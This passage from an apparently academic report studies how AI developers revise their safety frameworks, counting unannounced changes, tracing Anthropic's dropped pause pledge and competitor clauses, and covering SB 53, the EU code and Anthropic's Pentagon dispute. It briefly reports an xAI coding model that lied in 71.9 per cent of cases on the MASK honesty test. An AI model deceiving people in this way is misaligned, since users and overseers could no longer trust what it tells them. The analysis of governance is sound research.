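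A redline shows every textual difference, so on a redlined revision no change can be silent by definition. Zhu therefore set those five aside and traced twelve others, eight with an explanation and xAI's four without. The tracing took four steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version. A commitment is a statement in which the company binds itself to a practice at any strength, from "must" down to "may". A plain description in the present tense, such as "we test our models", counts as a firm promise.
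2. Find the passage in the newer version that governs the same matter, and record whether the company retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments with no predecessor count as added.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the people or bodies involved, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or the consequence of a result. New numbering and rewording at the same strength do not count.
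4. Read the company's explanation and ask whether someone who had read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The answer to the last question puts each change into one of three groups. A change is announced if the explanation mentions it and gives its direction, partly announced if the explanation mentions it without giving the direction, and silent if the explanation doesn't mention it. Microsoft, for instance, used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its list of changes mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but leaves out whether the interval grew or shrank, so Zhu counts the change as partly announced.

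There are two versions of the silent revision rate because people may disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its safety policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes. The company announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 67 per cent (58 / 86), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31 per cent (27 / 86). Stelling and colleagues hold up this revision as a model of openness, yet a reader who relied only on the company's explanation would have missed about a third of the changes entirely and fully understood only another third.

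The changes Anthropic announced included the end of its promise to pause training. It only partly announced that it had removed the rule that a large enough increase in a model's effective compute, a measure of training scale, would trigger a full assessment. It gave its new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that the old trigger was gone. Anthropic did not announce that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the basic ones. It also moved commitments about security audits into a separate compliance document but did not connect the two in its explanation.

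Some classifications are generous to the company, which makes the strict rate less strict than its name suggests. For example, Version 3.0 dropped a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in certain security situations. Anthropic did not mention weights in its announcement, but said it was replacing hard unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. Zhu first recorded the change as partly announced, then upgraded it to announced because the announcement identified the type of promise and the direction of the change. A reader of the announcement would know that some firm promises had gone, but not that this was one of them.

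### How much goes unannounced

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an explanation. On the strict reading, 252 of them were silent, or 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69). On the lenient reading, 118 were, or 30 per cent (26 to 35). The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading were cases like Microsoft's, in which the company pointed to the right area without identifying the change. When Google DeepMind removed the numbers from its threshold for AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels.

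For each revision, the table's last two columns show the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a promise, first as a share of changes to existing promises and then as a share of all material changes, including additions. The final column is calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, existing promises only | Weakened, with additions |
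|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% | 65% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% | 22% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% | 43% |
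| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% | 46% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 34 | – | – | 63% | 50% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 9 | – | – | 25% | 11% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | – | – | 71% | 55% |

xAI has a dash instead of a rate because it explained none of its 88 changes, and leaving those changes out of the average makes the industry look better. If they counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent. Leaving out Anthropic's redlined revisions makes the industry look worse, though probably only slightly. Zhu traced one of those revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found only five material changes.

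The rate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the text. A single line in a changelog may cover ten commitments without naming any, and an analyst who counts those ten as one will find fewer omissions. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the changelogs did not cover 49 per cent of 170 sections on the strict reading and 20 per cent on the lenient one. Changelogs are therefore more useful for deciding which parts of a framework to reread than for checking one particular promise.

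Itemised lists revealed slightly more than prose explanations, with strict rates of 61 per cent for lists and 70 for prose, but with only eight revisions the gap could be chance. Longer explanations revealed little more. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but contained only three separate items, for 86 changes. The silent rate was more closely related to the number of items than to the number of words, but that relation was also loose. Microsoft and Google DeepMind (for version 3.1) each listed six items, and their strict rates were 86 and 48 per cent.

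The redlined revision gives a cleaner comparison because Anthropic also explained the changes in a version history entry and in a changelog inside the document. The redline marked all five changes. A person who read only the other two explanations would have missed or only partly understood two of the changes.

Companies sometimes change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced at the same address or under the same version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in early 2025 Meta deleted a few words from version 1.1 without changing the version number. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and after the deletion it covered only those that exceed them.

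### Which way promises move

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions. In 230 of them (75 per cent, with an interval of 70 to 80), the company weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company is left out, so the result does not depend on any one developer.

The 75 per cent figure covers only changes to existing commitments and excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. Including these raises the total from 306 to 479 changes, of which 230 (48 per cent) weaken a commitment, about 16 per cent strengthen one and 36 per cent add one. It would therefore be wrong to report that three-quarters of all changes weaken a framework.

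There is a good case for counting additions. If a company replaces a clumsy rule with a better one on a different subject, the 75 per cent figure includes only the removal. New rules are also the main way a framework grows. The method makes weakening easier to record than strengthening. A promise that already says "will" is at the top of the wording scale and can only move down. If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, the method counts it as weakened. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share from 75 to 70 per cent.

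The case against including additions is that an addition does not make up for a lost promise. A new promise to hold an annual workshop, for example, does not offset the loss of a promise not to release a dangerous model. Some additions are only statements that the company "may" do something. Meta's 2026 revision alone accounts for 57 of the 173 additions, and without Meta, the weakening share with additions included would be 55 per cent. Some of the additions counted for Naver, a South Korean company, may not be new, because only a summary of its 2024 framework is still publicly available in English.

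The 75 per cent figure is more useful for deciding how far to rely on an existing promise, because it describes what happens to such promises when a company revises them. The 48 per cent figure is a better starting point for judging whether frameworks as a whole are becoming looser, but it cannot settle the question because it gives every change the same weight. Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a model it rated as high risk and now allows itself to deploy such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk, yet this counts as only one of 81 changes. The choice of figure matters less for Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's version 2, where most changes were weakenings on either count.

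Zhu also asked whether companies are quieter about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), against 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). One silent weakening concerned OpenAI's promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Version 2 has only an optional clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this. But the same list openly reports another unflattering change, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

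The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is the least secure of the main results. On the lenient reading it almost disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings silent and 30 per cent of strengthenings. Companies were about equally likely to mention both kinds of change, and the difference was mainly in how often they also said whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Zhu reports that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons include only two or four strengthenings. In Anthropic's version 3.0 the two rates were nearly the same, at 77 and 75 per cent.

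Much of the overall gap comes from a single revision, Google DeepMind's version 3.1, in which all six weakenings but only two of ten strengthenings were silent. Without that revision, 124 of 181 weakenings (69 per cent) and 26 of 44 strengthenings (59 per cent) were silent. With so few strengthenings, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Zhu's test gives odds of about 1 in 45 that the full gap would arise by chance, but it treats every change as independent, and changes within one revision share an author and an explanation. Zhu avoids relying on that kind of test for this reason when comparing lists with prose.

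### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model helped with the first classification of all 710 commitments, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then decided 244 cases individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three new runs of the model differed from at least some of the results in 249 cases, so Zhu reviewed those cases, had the model classify them again without access to the earlier answers, and resolved the remaining differences.

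The re-examination showed how much the lenient rate depends on judgement. That rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent as many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants a single number from the study.

Two other Claude models then classified a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' agreement with Zhu was 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

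The low alpha mostly reflects disagreement over the line between announced and partly announced changes. The coders rarely disagreed about whether a change was silent. On the sample, the strict rate was 58 per cent under Zhu's coding and 52 and 55 per cent under the two models' coding. The headline figure may therefore be a few points too high, but a different coder would probably still find that about half or more of all material changes were not clearly announced.

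A more serious weakness is that no human apart from Zhu classified anything independently. Zhu also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and resolved the disputes, and models that follow those rules can show only that the rules are clear. All the models also come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Nothing in the results suggests that this helped Anthropic, whose largest revision has a strict rate above the average, but using another developer's model would have been an easy extra check. Zhu has published the texts, rules and classifications, so others can repeat the work with human coders.

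Zhu acknowledges having no comparison group, so it is also unclear whether 64 per cent is high. Banks revising their codes of conduct and websites revising their privacy policies may announce even less.

### What the results say about the theories

Zhu draws on two of the theories described earlier. Structural secrecy fits the many partly announced changes, because the people who write a changelog describe a revision by theme, as they understood it, and leave out individual promises. But that should affect strengthened and weakened promises alike. Zhu uses decoupling to explain why weakenings are announced less, reasoning that an organisation with rules on display will talk more about what it adds than about what it loosens.

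The evidence favours decoupling only slightly, because the gap it depends on disappears on the lenient reading and shrinks by half without one Google DeepMind revision. Zhu also allows for an innocent explanation, that changelog writers are proud of their new procedures and write about those.

Decoupling also gives a company little reason to loosen its written rules, yet most changes to existing promises loosened them, which may even have brought the texts closer to what the companies do. Kydland and Prescott's argument about promises without penalties predicts loosening more naturally, but the data cannot confirm that explanation either. Zhu recorded what changed and whether the company announced it, but not what evidence or pressure came first, and a company that is learning will also sometimes loosen a rule that does not work.

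### The law asks for reasons

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the section does not require the justification to mention every change. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer complies with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

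According to Zhu, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Signing is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

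Zhu argues that both regimes require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, but a reader who wants to hold a company to its word first needs to know what changed. Microsoft's line about its update cadence, for example, names the subject and gives a reason, alignment with regulatory obligations. It could plausibly pass as a justification in California and a changelog in Europe, yet it omits the fact that the interval between updates has doubled.

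There is no sign that SB 53's duty to justify revisions has made them easier to follow since the law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three explained revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it. With so few revisions and a different mix of companies in each group, these rates do not show that the law failed, but they are a reason not to assume that revisions will become easier to follow without further action.

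Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would automatically meet this duty, but that seems too generous, because a redline shows every altered word without separating important edits from trivial ones or stating their direction. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in any document. A redline with a short annotated list would come closer to what Zhu proposes.

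Such a list would take a developer little effort, because whoever drafts a revision already has both texts open. A more likely objection is that companies would make fewer and vaguer promises so that they have less to report next time. Outsiders would also still need a company's reasons and evidence to judge whether a change, such as doubling the interval between reviews, reflected learning or drift.

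Regulators can try part of this without new legislation. The AI Office receives every update from the companies that signed the code, so it can already calculate silent revision rates itself.

### Watching the documents from outside

Until regulators monitor changes to safety policies, volunteers and campaigners do it. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu considers it the closest forerunner of the study, but notes that it does not turn its findings into a measure or test their reliability. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a stake in the verdicts it reaches.

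Unlike a comparison of texts, the log also records cases where a company appears to have broken its policy. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, describes several. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as "High" in cyberattack ability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring, at that rating, safeguards against the model itself acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. The text of the framework did not change, so a count of revisions would miss this dispute.

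Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In the same month, the company released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the system ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers, but has not confirmed, that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

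The log and the study of revisions together show that xAI's practice departed from its safety framework before the company changed the text. The August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9 per cent of cases, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Zhu found that the June 2026 version replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and that xAI published no explanation for the change.

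Gallagher also describes how a company might avoid the new duties on revision. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If the law applies only to the compliance framework, California's duty to justify changes may not have covered version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic explained that revision at length, but in that case it would have done so voluntarily.

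The compliance framework has its own changelog, which goes further than SB 53 requires. It lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the website that had hosted them, so readers could not check Anthropic's description of its changes against the earlier texts.

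## Following one promise: the pledge to pause and the clauses about competitors

This section follows Anthropic's pause commitment to show how a company came to give up a particular promise, which a count of changes cannot show. The commitment was part of the first safety framework any company published, and many rivals modelled their own frameworks on that one. Anthropic kept the commitment for 29 months and dropped it in February 2026, before it had ever led to a pause.

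### The promise and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) borrowed a scheme from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required stricter protections at each higher level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

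In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. It made one narrow exception, which would let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They give the example of a clearly bad actor whose reckless AI development is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

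Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, made the exception much wider. It applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" then, because its own models would add little to the total risk. It would also publicly acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. The change allowed Anthropic to excuse its own risks by pointing to its rivals, which it had refused to do in 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists eleven notable changes for version 2.0, but not the broader exception.

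The pause rule itself still looked firm. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic promised to:

- use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the model's weights on an isolated network;
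- withdraw the model, or delete its weights, if interim measures were not enough;
- pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

The requirements for higher levels stayed vague. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new level before training models that reached the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 protections to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights. It argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to bypass a model's filters than to steal the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic adopted the argument in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 protections for its own models.

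### From a promise to a recommendation

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The measures it will take regardless include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights from state-level thieves, which version 2.2 required as a minimum for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, is now only a recommendation.

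Anthropic also replaced the footnote about rivals with an appendix. The first two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, which at that point meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
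- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment works much like the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. But Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The first two commitments also depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic expects to lack in many cases. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to default to strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now defaults to weaker ones and will strengthen them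 if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must describe the danger in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are no safer, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not regard as "hard commitments".

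Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leadership or the Trust decides whether the redactions are that extensive.

### Anthropic's reasons

The fullest defence is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped the non-profit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He is therefore defending his own work, though he also criticises his earlier design.

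Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint. He does not name these companies, which makes the claim hard to check. If he is wrong about them, giving up the promise may itself have made restraint harder, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms at moderate levels of risk hold back only if they expect others to do so.

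A second argument is that the promised safeguards may not be achievable. Karnofsky says people generally took the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing this within two years. He sees no way to do it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, to be "currently not possible". But the minimum under Anthropic's old policy corresponded roughly to the level below, SL4, so the quotation does not show that Anthropic's requirement was impossible.

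Nine months earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky, who later became the policy's lead author, had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, before that version appeared. For about a year, the published promise was firmer than he thought wise.

Third, the old rule gave staff a reason not to report danger. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than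 it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the risks were acceptable, not a pause. Still, the episode supports Karnofsky's point that a lot depended on uncertain judgements. Anthropic also removed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

The fourth reason is that dangerous abilities proved harder to recognise than Anthropic had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. The original plan was to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone without clear evidence,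 most people would see it as a false alarm.

Some of this counts as learning, because Anthropic had tried to apply its thresholds for more than two years and could describe how they failed. The argument about competition is different, because Anthropic already had rivals when it promised to pause in 2023. Karnofsky maintains that the revision was prompted mainly by design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. However, Anthropic's official announcement lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the three causes of the policy's problems.

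To meet the old policy's ASL-3 standard, teams across the company built and maintained filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very much like the policy. He thinks it was mostly due to having a public goal that the leadership supported, and that the threat of a pause contributed little. But the teams worked under both, so nobody can separate the effects. The Roadmap keeps public goals without the threat, and its results may show how much the threat mattered.

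### Criticism and replies

Critics such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz see the change mainly as a breach of trust, because people had relied on a promise that Anthropic then withdrew. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He asks readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

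This reply leaves out the value of committing in advance, which depends on others expecting the promise to be kept. If Anthropic may drop a promise whenever it finds a better plan, rivals and governments can rely only on its current judgement. Karnofsky answers that the company cannot change the policy at will, because the revision took a year of hard work. But most of the people who had to be convinced were inside the company.

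Others object to Anthropic's attitude to regulation. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that it seemed to refuse responsibility for getting better laws. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky thinks the revision might help, because in it Anthropic openly tells regulators that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

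Williams and Freund say their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still think so, but their overall view became more positive, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing protections and its new reports would reveal more about internal models than any other company does. They also preferred an open admission to the two ways Anthropic could have kept the promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding.

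Williams and Freund reach this conclusion partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. Someone who had expected Anthropic to keep its promise has less reason to agree. They also remain critical of the new arrangements, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain level.

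They also worry that rivals will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will copy both. He doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in companies admitting that they wouldn't. He concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Risk Report, and relies on outsiders to compare the reports and pressure companies whose reports are poor.

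### The first months of the new policy

Anthropic published its first Risk Report and Roadmap together with version 3.0, so their publication is little evidence of whether it will keep to a schedule. The six-month limit put the next report's deadline in late August 2026.

By 2 April, Anthropic had reported meeting two Roadmap goals. It had launched several "moonshot" projects on information security and finished an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are modest successes, because a company can launch a project or write a report whenever it chooses. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test. Its policy log up to late May lists no missed goals.

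Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the commitments about competitors do not apply. This states an intention but doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

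The most important strengthening came in version 3.2, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic grades itself. In version 3.4 Anthropic also promised to disclose when it has redacted a public report, but it cut the number of employees who must receive the full text from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200. Anthropic says some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The smaller readership matters because version 3.0 relied on staff who had read the full report to object if Anthropic redacted too much from the public version.

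A more technical revision affects when the remaining promises apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 adds that the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much.

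Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and that AI tools bring it back to the earlier pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress would not be a sign of it. The aim is reasonable, and the changelog states the consequence openly. But the same definition determines when external review can become mandatory and when the first two commitments about competitors apply, so making it harder to meet also postpones those duties.

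### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

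The last condition sets a minimum that Anthropic's 2024 clause lacked, but that minimum depends on how strong the careless rival's protections are. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be stricter. Stelling and colleagues warn about companies lowering their standards together, and several developers with such clauses could do this until all were only slightly stricter than the least careful one.

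Google DeepMind is less explicit. Its February 2025 framework recommended security levels for the whole field and argued that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not adopt them. That argument gives Google a reason to wait for others, but does not set out the conditions that would release it from a particular safeguard.

| Framework | Starting point | Behaviour of others that matters | Consequence |
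|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Required safeguards | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Required safeguards | A developer nears or passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels | Others do not adopt similar protections | Google sees less value in its own, but sets no rule |
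| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay stricter than that developer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's own plans | Competitors are far behind, or all of them are careful | Anthropic must delay if its safeguards are not good enough |

Competition also influenced promises about how customers may use AI. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025 and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law. In a company blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described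 a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Like Anthropic in its case against pausing alone, they argued that abstaining would leave AI development to worse actors.

### A refusal that held

Anthropic faced a similar choice in the week it dropped its pause commitment. In July 2025 it had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, whose terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree and threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused.

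Dario Amodei refused, arguing that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons permanently. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth went ahead with the designation, which is normally applied to suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits, though critics doubted they were as strong.

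Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the government may punish a supplier in this way.

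### Why one commitment held

The argument from competition alone cannot explain the difference. If Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a less careful company could supply the technology instead, and a rival did sign immediately. The reasoning behind version 3.0 would therefore have supported accepting those terms.

The kind of loss at stake probably mattered more. A long pause would have threatened Anthropic's place among the leading developers, which it considers essential to its mission. The Pentagon contract was small by comparison, and losing it would not have stopped the company from training better models. But refusing was risky, because Hegseth had already threatened the much more damaging designation. The refusal also brought public support and a surge in downloads of the Claude app. Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits, but they make it harder to treat the refusal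 as pure sacrifice.

The two promises also required different things. Anthropic only had to withhold permission for two named uses to keep its terms with the Pentagon, but to keep the pause commitment it had to decide whether an ambiguous threshold had been crossed and then build protections it had never fully defined. Good reasons for revising a promise like the pause commitment are easier to find, and it is harder for outsiders to tell whether they are the real reasons.

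Finally, Anthropic could change its safety policy with its own board's approval, at a time of its choosing and before the promise had required it to give anything up. The restrictions on military use were in a contract, and the other party was publicly demanding that Anthropic drop them by a fixed date, so giving way would have been an obvious surrender. Two cases at one company cannot show which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a pause commitment would be more durable if it named a specific act to refrain from and if the developer needed outside consent to change it.

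## Changes of ownership and control

A company can weaken its safety policy, or dissolve a safety team as OpenAI did in 2024, without outside approval. Changing its owners or legal form is usually harder, because investors, courts or state officials may have a right to object. These changes also produce charters, stock-market filings and court records. Outsiders can use these to work out who has the power to overrule whom, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone has used that power to stop something profitable.

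### OpenAI as a charity and as a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a non-profit in Delaware in December 2015. It had no shareholders, so its directors had final authority over its managers, and a state attorney general could sue if the directors misused charitable assets. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the non-profit collected about $130 million in donations.

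Emails that OpenAI later published show that the founders were already discussing a for-profit company in 2017. Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, wanted majority ownership and control, and the other founders refused. Musk left the board in February 2018 and wrote later that year that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year.

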